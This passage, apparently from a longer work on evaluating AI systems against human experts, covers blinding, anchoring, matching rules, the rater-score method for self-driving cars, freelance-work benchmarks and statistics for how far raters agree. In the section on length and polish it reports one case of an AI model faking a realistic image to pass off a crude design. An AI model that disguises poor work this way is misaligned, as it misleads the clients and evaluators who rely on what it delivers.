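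Each rater should see the decisions in a different random order. People get tired, and their standards drift as they work. If the machine's decision always came second, these effects could look like a difference in quality.

Lastly, the cases must be new to the machine. Developers can tune a program until it handles the cases they have, and a language model may have read published cases during training. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested for the second problem with 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier version of o1 found the diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the later group had only about 34 cases, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Unpublished cases avoid both problems if the developers have not used them.

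### The Doctronic study

Doctronic, the company whose program renews prescriptions in Utah's pilot, has also compared its AI with clinicians, but without most of these safeguards. In *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025), Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, who all own equity in the company, studied 500 consecutive urgent-care encounters from the first week of March 2025. The AI questioned each patient by text chat, then wrote a note with a ranked list of at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note.

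GPT-4 then compared the two notes and rated the top diagnoses as matching in 405 encounters (81%) and the treatment plans as compatible in 496 (99.2%). A physician re-read the pairs whose top diagnoses had not matched, but was not blinded because the AI's notes were easy to recognise.

The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in nine. In another 36, both notes gave the same diagnosis and the model judge had missed the match. The physician could not decide between the notes in the other 17. These add up to 97 pairs, but 405 matches out of 500 leave only 95. Hayat and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is too small to change the result much. More seriously, they write in their abstract that the diagnoses were "equivalent" in all the pairs where the physician preferred neither note, including the 17 undecided ones.

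Using consecutive encounters was one of the study's better choices, because they fairly represent routine urgent care in early March, when sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis were the most common complaints. But such a sample contains too few dangerous cases to show how the AI handles them, even though Hayat and colleagues report that none of the four incompatible plans carried an immediate or high risk of harm. If one patient in 100 had a dangerous illness, the sample would include five, and the AI could disagree with the clinician about four of them and still score 99.2%. The researchers also excluded encounters with incomplete transcripts, which would have raised the score if patients were more likely to give up when the chat was going badly.

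Showing clinicians the AI's note first probably raised it too. In one of the four pairs of notes in the paper's appendix, for a woman with thrush, the clinician's prescription repeats the AI's almost word for word. In another, the clinician's plan reads "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient", where "intake" apparently means the AI's note. The model judge counted both pairs of plans as compatible, but in the second pair it was largely comparing the AI's plan with itself.

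Nobody knows how large this effect was. If clinicians working alone would have agreed with the AI on 70% of diagnoses, they would have needed to adopt its answer in just over a third of the remaining cases to reach 81% agreement. Hayat and colleagues found that paired notes shared fewer than 9% of their words on average, but this does not rule out anchoring, because a clinician who writes "See intake" accepts much of the AI's note without repeating any of it.

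Agreement may have been lower because the clinicians could ask further questions and look at the patient, which gave them information the AI lacked. One clinician learned that a woman with a sore throat had a daughter with strep throat, and diagnosed strep. The AI ranked a viral infection first, and its note does not mention the daughter. The missing information may explain the disagreement, but a good urgent-care doctor would probably ask about sick relatives, so the disagreement still counts partly against the AI.

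The model judge had lenient instructions, under which a diagnosis matched a related condition or complication, such as leg swelling with deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. Two plans could count as compatible even if only one called for a test before treatment. In the strep case, the judge rated the plans compatible although the AI recommended an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep and the clinician intended to treat at once. But the judge also missed the 36 shared diagnoses, often because the clinician's wording was vague. Its errors on diagnoses therefore raised measured agreement in some cases and lowered it in others, while the rules for plans mostly raised it.

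The physician who re-read the notes knew which were the AI's and might have favoured either side. With only one reader, we can't tell whether another would have reached the same verdicts. The clinicians also had less reason to write full notes, because the AI had already written one. For a woman with pain in her side, the clinician's entire diagnosis was "flank pain", while the AI listed kidney stones and a kidney infection and recommended tests for both. The physician preferred the AI's note, perhaps rightly, but the score of 35 to nine partly reflects how much each side wrote.

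### Re-examining only the disagreements

The physician re-read only the pairs that the judge had called different, so the re-reading could turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. Hayat and colleagues rightly do not add the 36 missed matches to the 405, which would give an agreement rate of 441 out of 500, or 88.2%. Some of the 405 matches may have been false, especially under rules that equate leg swelling with a blood clot. If 5% of them were, the corrected rate would be about 84%.

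The same thing happens when the second look is meant to establish who was right. In an example from the FDA's guidance, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. A definitive test on the nine disagreements shows that the new test was right in eight. Some investigators would then correct the older test's eight errors and report 219 agreements out of 220, or 99.5%. But running the definitive test on everyone shows that both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, so the new test's accuracy is 212 out of 220, or 96.4%.

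Because this procedure re-examines only disagreements, even a meaningless second review raises the score. For example, settling each of the nine disagreements by coin toss would raise apparent agreement to about 98%. According to *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, the size of the bias depends on the accuracy of all three tests and the proportion of abnormal samples.

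The remedy is to re-examine some of the agreements as well. In the Doctronic study, the physician could have read all the disagreements and a random 100 of the 405 matches. Each of those 100 would stand for about four matches, so finding five false matches would imply about 20 among all 405. The reviewing physician would also need to look for matches in which the AI and the clinician had made the same mistake, like the metformin renewal that both the program and the physician wrongly approved.

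### The case for the design, and a better one

Hayat and colleagues justify measuring agreement by arguing that the right answer is sometimes ambiguous. They consider the treatment plan a better test when a diagnosis is uncertain, which is reasonable because a patient with a viral sore throat needs much the same care whether the note says "viral infection" or "viral pharyngitis". They used real patients, whereas many earlier studies used written cases. They also published the judge's instructions, which allowed readers to see how lenient the instructions were.

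The paper lists among its limitations that the findings show agreement, not accuracy, and that the AI's notes may have anchored the clinicians. It recommends testing clinicians without the notes and following patients up afterwards. These points answer most of the objections well, but they do not fit the paper's conclusion that the AI can "autonomously and safely" assess patients. The design supports a narrower claim, that clinicians who had read the AI's note usually wrote down a compatible diagnosis and plan.

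A better study could keep the consecutive patients and the AI chat. The clinician would see each patient without the AI's note and record a diagnosis and plan. The software would then reveal the note before the visit ended, so the clinician could still act on anything useful in it. Other physicians would decide from the chat transcript alone, so their decisions could be compared with the AI's on the same information. If their decisions differed from the treating clinician's, the evaluator could check whether the AI had failed to ask something important.

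Someone independent of the company would put all the plans into a common format. Three physicians would mark the plans in random order without being told the source of each, and would also guess it. They would mark every pair of plans, or all the pairs that disagree and a random sample of those that agree. The evaluator would report abandoned chats along with the other results, and would add a separate sample of perhaps 200 patients whose dangerous illnesses had looked minor at first.

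The AMIE study came close to this design. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues hid AMIE's treatment plans from the clinicians, and three blinded physicians rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans for each patient. The raters found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. However, the clinicians received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians who had been able to review the material reported in 57% of their 44 surveys that the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

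That influence could also have affected the reference standard. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. No diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the internists often had to rely on the opinion of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE's diagnoses tended to match the final one more often in these patients than in those with a confirming test. These patients' illnesses may have been easier to diagnose, or AMIE may have influenced the answer used to score it. Recording the clinicians' diagnoses before they saw the list would have helped separate the two explanations.

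## Choosing the question to put to the experts

When a program decides on a prescription renewal request, an evaluator can ask a physician what she would do, whether the program's decision is acceptable, whether it is better than a colleague's, or how good it is on a scale from 1 to 10. If the program approved the request, she might say, without contradicting herself, that she would have referred the patient instead, that the approval is acceptable, that a colleague's referral was better, and that the approval rates a 6. A study would count the approval as an error if it asked only what she would do, but as a success if it asked only whether the approval was acceptable.

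### What each question measures

Asking experts what they would do measures whether the program agrees with them. Each expert has to work through the whole case, which takes time, but the evaluator can reuse the answers to score every later version of the program, whereas ratings of the program's decisions need redoing whenever those decisions change. The main weakness is that two decisions either match or they don't, so a harmless difference counts as much as a dangerous one. Someone also has to decide how similar two decisions must be to match, and a strict rule can make a good program look bad.

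Asking experts whether a decision is acceptable allows for different but sound options, and checking a decision usually takes less work than making one. But the answer depends on the standard the expert has in mind, which could be anything from "I would do this myself" to "I would not report a colleague for it", so the evaluator has to specify it. The question also doesn't distinguish a barely adequate decision from an excellent one, so two programs could both score 95% even if experts nearly always preferred one of them.

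Asking which of two decisions is better would reveal that preference. But the expert must then examine two decisions, and comparing every pair among ten programs takes 45 comparisons per case. The answer also shows only which decision is better, not whether either is acceptable. If one program renews a dangerous drug for 90 days and another renews it for 30, an expert may reasonably prefer the second, even though neither program should have renewed the drug.

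A scale can record both that a decision is bad and how bad it is. However, experts use the numbers differently, and small changes in wording can change the order of the results. In *AI Decision-Making Performance in Maternal–Fetal Medicine*, 22 specialists in high-risk pregnancy scored recommendations from 1 to 10. They gave Google's Gemini a slightly higher average for agreement (7.0) than OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 (6.6), but Gemini scored significantly below physicians for accuracy, while ChatGPT-4 did not. Each specialist scored 100 recommendations in about 40 minutes, or 24 seconds per recommendation, which suggests that many of the scores were first impressions.

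Averages of such scores can also hide rare disasters. A program that scores 9 on nine decisions and 0 on a tenth, for a fatal error, averages 8.1, which is higher than a program that scores 8 on all ten. An evaluator who uses a scale should therefore report how many decisions received the lowest score.

### The K Health study

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, collected enough information to answer all of these questions about the same patients. They studied Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic that uses an AI made by K Health. Patients answer about 25 questions in a chat. The AI uses their answers and medical records to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and can scroll down to read the AI's suggestions, though nobody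 knows how often the physicians did so.

Software counted the AI and the physician as agreeing only if the group of diagnoses, the drug and its dose, the type of laboratory tests, and any urgent or non-urgent referral all matched. They agreed in 262 of 461 visits.

Four experienced physicians then adjudicated all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. Two of them independently reviewed each of these visits for about 20 minutes and scored the AI's recommendations and the physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. If their scores differed by more than one level, they discussed the case with a third adjudicator. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

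| Question | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Did they make the same decisions? | 56.8% of visits | 56.8% of visits |
| Was the decision at least reasonable? | 86% | 79% |
| Whose decision scored higher? (equal in 67.9%) | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Was the decision optimal? | 77.1% | 67.1% |

The adjudicators answered only on the four-point scale, and the second and third rows were calculated from their scores. They might have answered a direct question about acceptability or preference somewhat differently. Even so, the verdict clearly depends on the question. An evaluator who treated the physicians' decisions as correct would conclude that the AI was wrong in 43% of visits. The adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations less than optimal in 23% of visits, and the physicians' decisions in 33%.

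The strict matching rule is one reason agreement was so low. The Doctronic study, also of virtual urgent care, used a much looser rule and found 99.2% agreement on plans. The two AIs may differ in quality, but these percentages can't be used to compare them.

The adjudicators' scale favoured the AI wherever clinical guidelines were explicit, because it defined optimal management partly as following guidelines, and K Health had built rules based on them into its AI. Physicians who departed from a guideline for a good reason could still score well, because adjudicators considered the context. The AI did best on urinary symptoms, where it scored higher than the physician in 40.8% of visits and lower in 9.2%. Urinary symptoms made up a fifth of all visits but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's net lead. Adjudicators often faulted physicians for not ordering urine tests for patients with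 recurrent infections.

The adjudicators also knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the formats differed, and K Health employees took part in the adjudication. They read transcripts instead of watching the videos, so they could not see what a physician may have noticed about a patient's appearance. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its recommendations because of uncertainty about how urgent the case was, so the 77.1% does not cover some of the hardest cases. More than half of the disagreements needed a third adjudicator, so even experienced physicians with 20 minutes per case often found it hard to judge how good a decision was.

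### Scoring a driver against several good manoeuvres

Developers of self-driving cars have long asked a version of "what would you do?" by comparing the machine's planned path with the path that a human driver, or an earlier system, took. The usual measure is average distance error, the mean distance between the two paths over the next few seconds. It works badly when more than one manoeuvre is sound. Suppose there is a box in the road and the recorded driver passed two metres to the left of it. A machine that plans to pass two metres to the right is four metres from the recorded path at the box, so it scores worse than a machine that plans to drive straight into the box, which is only two metres from that path.

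In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, propose an alternative, the Rater Feedback Score. Their dataset contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road. For each situation they score, a model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software reduces these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12, and trained raters pick three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points. The raters deduct two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more if a path has several faults.

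The machine being tested then plans its own path without seeing the graded ones. At three seconds and at five seconds, software compares it with each graded path:

score = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δlong / τlong, Δlat / τlat)

Here s is the raters' score for the graded path. Δlong and Δlat are the distances between the two paths along the road and across it, and τlong and τlat are the tolerances. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. At low speeds they are half as large. A machine that stays within both tolerances gets the full score s, and one that strays to twice the tolerance gets a tenth of it. The software takes the best result among the three graded paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

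Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second towards the box. The raters gave 10 to steering left around it, 8 to braking behind it, and 3 to swerving late. The machine steers left. At three seconds it is 2 metres further along than the highest-graded path and 0.5 metres to the side, so m is 0.5 and it scores 10. At five seconds it is 3.6 metres further along, which is within the tolerance, but 2.25 metres to the side, so m is 2.25 / 1.8 = 1.25 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.6. The average of the two scores is 7.8. If the recorded driver had braked, the distance measure would have penalised this good manoeuvre heavily.

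The two measures rank real systems differently. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the measures across 19 systems that researchers submitted to Waymo. One system had one of the smallest distance errors but a lower rater score than most of the others.

The raters' score has weaknesses too. A sound manoeuvre that is not among the three graded paths gets the minimum score of 4, the same as turning right where every graded path turns left. An average of 7 could therefore mean that a system drove perfectly in half of the situations and got the minimum in the rest. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules of its public competition, applies the minimum only to paths outside the tolerances. Under that version, a system scores lower for following a path that the raters gave 2 than for taking one they did not grade.

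As written, the grading scheme is also lenient. A path whose only fault was a collision would lose two points and score 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues regard as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. In practice, raters would presumably find further faults in a path that ended in a crash. They also grade with hindsight, because they can see what the other road users did next, and the machine cannot.

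Waymo used a simulator called Waymax to test whether the score identifies good driving. According to the supplement to *WOD-E2E*, the simulated car followed the paths the raters had graded while other road users reacted to it. The simulator recorded collisions, progress, and whether the car left the road or its route. The path that did best on these measures was also the raters' favourite in 82% of cases, whereas average distance error identified the best-performing path in 51%. If the choice was always among three paths, guessing would achieve about 33%. The agreement with the simulation results supports the raters' judgement of these paths, which were chosen in advance, but it does not directly test the formula that turns closeness to a path into a score for another driving system.

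No machine drove in that test either, because the car could not change its plan. In closed-loop driving, each decision changes what the machine sees next. A car that drifts half a metre to the left has to plan its next move from there, perhaps in a position it never met in training. Small errors can build up until it leaves the lane, or it may recover well from a poor start. A score for a single five-second plan cannot show either outcome, or how a cyclist would respond if the machine hesitated. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that simulating the car's cameras realistically would have cost too much.

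### Comparing a machine's work with a professional's

The Remote Labor Index combines a comparison with a question about acceptability. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and video games. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

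- it does not satisfy the brief as well, and a reasonable client would not accept it
- it satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it
- it does both, and is better overall

The automation rate is the share of projects that get either of the last two verdicts. Three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. The instruction to think like a reasonable client is meant to limit the influence of personal taste. Evaluators should also forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the freelancer's has similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

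Scale AI, a data company, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety created the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, so three votes on each of the 240 projects take about 137 hours for each AI system. The *RLI* states that this makes it difficult to test new systems often.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the work was bad. The best system in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. When the evaluators instead compared two AI systems' work and could call a tie, they agreed in 56.9% of cases, compared with 33% for random answers. They seldom chose opposite winners, so most of the disagreement was about whether one system had won or the two had tied. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on the automation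 rate to fall as AI work improved and its faults became harder to spot.

They also re-examined every pass, because a few mistaken ones would have distorted such a low rate. They checked 50 random projects for mistaken failures and found none. Evaluators could still have wrongly failed up to 5.8% of projects, more than twice the reported automation rate. A larger sample of failures would have made the original figure more precise.

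Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page for the model. Some of the rise comes from better conditions. The 2025 systems could spend at most $30 on each project, whereas Fable 5 could spend $150, use professional design software, and revise its work after criticism from a second AI agent. The models have also improved a great deal. Anthropic's table gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor of Fable 5.2.

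The index includes no second professional for comparison, so 41.3% can't be read as the share of a professional's standard that AI has reached. The freelancer's work is the benchmark and passes by definition. If another competent freelancer did the same 240 projects, evaluators would surely prefer the original in some of them. Without knowing how often, nobody can say what score would amount to parity. MYCIN's first evaluations also lacked a score for a second expert.

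A different standard can also produce a much harsher result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks also differed, so the two results do not conflict. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A high score would therefore not show that AI could take over a freelancer's whole job, which includes finding out what the client wants.

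### Length, polish and confidence

Experts who rate a decision also react to how it looks. One project in the index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but the Center for AI Safety found that it had been faked with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator could have discovered only by opening the design file.

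The Center also ran an experiment that suggests how much such surfaces can matter. It built an AI judge and adjusted it until the judge passed about as much work from older models as human evaluators did, then gave it work from newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators. The Center attributes the gap to the judge's poor command of professional software, which kept it from inspecting the work properly. Hurried experts might make the same mistake, though the experiment did not test them.

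*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) provides more direct evidence that a confident tone affects people. Crowdworkers rated language model answers written to vary in assertiveness, and perceived fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. Specialists may be harder to fool in their own field, but an evaluator should not count on that when the specialists have 24 seconds per answer.

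Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may really be better, as some of the Doctronic AI's fuller notes may have been. The same difficulty arises with AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in Anthropic's table. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon score almost the same against a checklist, at 61.2% and 61.8%, but Opus leads by 189 Elo points in head-to-head comparisons, which on the usual scale means winning about three times in four. The graders, who may have been models and not people, could have preferred Opus's style or noticed real strengths that the checklist left out.

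A common format and a length limit, as in the AMIE study, remove some of the effect of writing style on ratings, though a limit can cut useful content. To measure the effect that remains, the evaluator can write some of the decisions in two versions with the same facts and recommendations, one brief and plain and the other long and assured, and show each rater only one version of each decision. If the long, assured versions score half a point higher on average, a half-point lead for the machine may be due to its prose.

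Editing expressions of confidence needs more care, because an honest statement of doubt is part of a good decision. If a program approves a prescription renewal but warns that the kidney test is a year old, the warning is useful to the physician, and deleting it to make the styles match changes the decision. It is better to keep such statements and ask the raters separately whether the facts justify them.

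## Measuring how far the experts agree with each other and themselves

Two physicians may disagree even when they answer the same clear question about the same renewal request. An evaluator needs to know how often this happens before using their answers as a standard, because no program can match both physicians when they contradict each other. The evaluator also needs to know how often each physician would contradict herself if asked again.

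### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but takes no account of luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If one expert approves a share a of the cases and the other a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when the experts always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

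Suppose physicians A and B decide 100 requests at each of two clinics.

| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 45 | 85 |
| Both refer | 45 | 5 |
| Only A approves | 5 | 5 |
| Only B approves | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

At the first clinic, each physician approves half of the requests, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. They agree 90% of the time, which is 40 of the possible 50 percentage points above chance, so kappa is 0.80. At the second clinic, each physician approves 90% of the requests, so chance agreement is 82%. They also agree 90% of the time, but this is only 8 of the possible 18 points above chance, so kappa is about 0.44.

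Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe this combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox that biases the statistic. But the low kappa also reflects a real weakness, because B refers only five of the ten patients A refers at the second clinic, compared with 45 of 50 at the first. If referral protects patients from a dangerous drug, the physicians are much less reliable at the second clinic.

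Kappa is also less precise when one decision is rare. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.68 to 0.92 at the first clinic and about 0.16 to 0.73 at the second.

### Gwet's AC1

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two options, the estimate is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average share of cases that the two experts approve. It cannot exceed 50%. The assumption is that experts guess only in some cases, so if they approve nearly everything, it is probably because most of the requests are easy. AC1 is 0.80 at the first clinic, the same as kappa. At the second, the chance estimate falls to 18% and AC1 rises to 0.88.

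AC1 therefore stays close to percentage agreement when one decision is rare, and has the same main fault. The program that approved all 1,000 requests without reading them agreed with the physician on 95%, which gives a kappa of zero but an AC1 of 0.95. An evaluator who wants to catch such a program should not rely on AC1. It is best to publish the four counts, as in the table above, so that readers can calculate either statistic and see how often the experts agree on referrals.

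### Ordered options, scores and larger panels

Some decisions have ordered options, such as renewing for 90 days, renewing for 30 days, or referring. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 90 and 30 days the same as one between 90 days and a referral. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. A two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, because the choice can change the result considerably.

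Cohen's kappa compares only two experts. Krippendorff's alpha suits larger panels, even when some experts skipped cases, and works for categories, ordered options and numbers. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the cases at random.

For numerical scores, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the cases rather than differences between the experts or random error. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) cite a recommendation to use at least 30 cases and three raters. They also stress that an ICC cannot be interpreted unless the researchers state which version they used.

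The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can measure either consistency or absolute agreement. If one physician always scores two points lower than another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. The ICC can also describe the reliability of either a single expert or the average of the panel. If the ICC for a single expert is 0.30, the ICC for the average of three is about 0.56, because some of their errors cancel out. Reporting only the panel's ICC would make the individual experts look more reliable than they are.

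### The trouble with "substantial"

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

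The physicians in the example disagree on ten requests at each clinic, but their agreement is labelled "substantial" at one and "moderate" at the other. The confidence interval at the second clinic runs from "slight" to "substantial". The labels are even less suitable for AC1, since the agreement of the program that read nothing would be labelled "almost perfect". In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

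A label also does not show the consequences of disagreement. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in milk teeth, notes that agreement good enough for psychology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work. An evaluator can describe the consequences directly. If a clinic handles 1,000 requests a week and its physicians disagree on 10% of them, the decision for 100 patients a week depends on which physician opens the request.

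### What agreement meant in a study of nail disorders

Checking what a statistic counts is also important. Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026), in *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, showed 20 photographs of nail disorders to 17 dermatologists and four free AI models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Each dermatologist and model gave a first diagnosis and up to three alternatives. The figures below count an answer as correct if any of these diagnoses was right.

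| Group | Correct answers | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six residents | 68.3% | 0.57 |
| Six board-certified dermatologists | 79.2% | 0.74 |
| Five nail experts | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Four AI models | 35.0% | 0.66 |
| All dermatologists compared with the AI models | | −0.27 |

Agreement rises with experience, and the dermatologists agree poorly with the AI models. However, AC1 here measures how often two raters were both right or both wrong, regardless of which disease they named. Two residents would count as agreeing if one mistook a tumour for psoriasis and the other mistook it for a fungal infection.

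The nail experts were almost always right, so they could hardly have scored low on this measure of agreement. If each had missed 4% of the cases at random, their AC1 would have been 0.92, which is what it was. Their agreement therefore adds no information beyond their accuracy.

The gap in accuracy could also explain the negative score. One group was right 80.3% of the time and the other 35%, so AC1 would be about −0.16 even if their mistakes were unrelated. The observed score of −0.27 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.77 to 0.22, which includes both −0.16 and zero. Brand and colleagues interpret the result as a "fundamental discrepancy in diagnostic reasoning", but they would have to compare the diagnoses themselves, including the wrong ones, to show that. They also altered the photographs slightly so that the models could not simply recognise them, and they acknowledge that this may have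 reduced the models' performance more than the dermatologists'.

### Why experts disagree

Suppose one physician approves a metformin renewal and another refers the patient. One of them may have made a slip, such as misreading the date of a kidney test. If the evaluator shows that physician the request again some weeks later, she will probably decide differently and, on seeing her first answer, call it a mistake. Slips usually follow no pattern across cases. Training the experts and giving them more time should reduce slips.

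The physicians may instead have had different information, perhaps because only one opened the laboratory results. The evaluator can ask each to list the facts she relied on, then give both the same complete file. If they now agree, the evaluator needs to improve the case files, and training would not help.

Vague instructions cause disagreements that look like differences of opinion. If two physicians are told to refer patients "at significant risk", one may count nausea as a risk and the other only hospital admission. Asking them to restate the instruction in their own words will reveal the difference. The evaluator should then rewrite the instruction, train the physicians on worked examples, and measure agreement on new cases, since they may remember what they agreed about the old ones.

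Physicians who understand the question the same way can still have different thresholds for referral. Suppose two physicians rank 100 patients in the same order of risk, but one refers the riskiest 10 and the other the riskiest 30. They agree on 80 patients, with a kappa of only 0.41. To detect this, the evaluator can compare their referral rates and have them score each patient's risk as well as decide whether to refer.

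Air traffic controllers differ in a similar way over how much space to leave between aircraft. For *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues ran simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, whose preferred distances tended to fall into two clusters. Controllers generally responded better to a computer's advice when it aimed for a distance close to the one they preferred. Training should remove such differences only when there is a good reason to prefer one threshold, such as a regulation or evidence about harm.

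Finally, experts may value different things. One physician may worry most about the drug's side effects, and the other about leaving a diabetic patient untreated. To test for this, the evaluator can ask both to estimate the probability of each harm separately from the decision. If their estimates match but their decisions differ, they are probably weighing the harms differently. A difference in thresholds often has the same cause. Training that imposed one physician's priorities on the other would only hide the disagreement, so it is more honest to report results for each point of view.

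Differing values may explain why three psychiatrists agreed so little in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). They used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems, and the ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. In interviews, they described different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and sensitivity to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from incompatible clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not remove it.

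The interviews support that conclusion, but other causes may have contributed. Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which could partly reflect different thresholds. For one of the qualities, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means the experts disagreed more than they would by chance. But alpha can be negative even when experts rank the responses in the same order, if one expert is consistently much harsher than another. The psychiatrists also saw only short texts, without a patient's history, so they may have imagined different patients. Adding a description of the patient to some of the messages would show how much this mattered.

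### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An evaluator must know how consistent each expert's own decisions are in order to tell passing lapses from lasting differences between experts. The MUFASA project, a European study of automation in air traffic control, came across this issue while testing whether controllers would accept advice from a computer that solved problems exactly as they did. No such computer existed, so the researchers secretly replayed the controllers' own solutions as automated advice.

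*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment, in which sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, worked through two-minute simulations of busy airspace. In each simulation, two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, and the controller had to turn them or change their speed. Each of the four basic situations appeared four times, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed so that the controllers would not recognise it.

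Two weeks after these first sessions, the same controllers returned to work with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same situation, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved it differently but safely. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. Afterwards, they reported that they had not recognised any of the solutions as their own.

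The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', a statistically significant difference. They also responded about a second faster to their own. Sources differ slightly on how many of the 256 replays of their own solutions they rejected. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project, gives 61 (23.8%), while Westin's thesis gives 64 (25%), which fits the thesis's other totals.

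This is an imperfect measure of how often the controllers changed their minds, because they devised solutions in the first sessions but judged suggestions in the later ones. A controller might accept a solution she would not have chosen again, or reject an acceptable one because the researchers had encouraged her to look for one she preferred. The controllers had also practised in the meantime and may have found better solutions.

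### Three possible explanations

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested whether the controllers had rejected their own solutions because they were inconsistent, because they distrusted the source of the advice, or because the display made the advice hard to understand. They recruited 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine in training.

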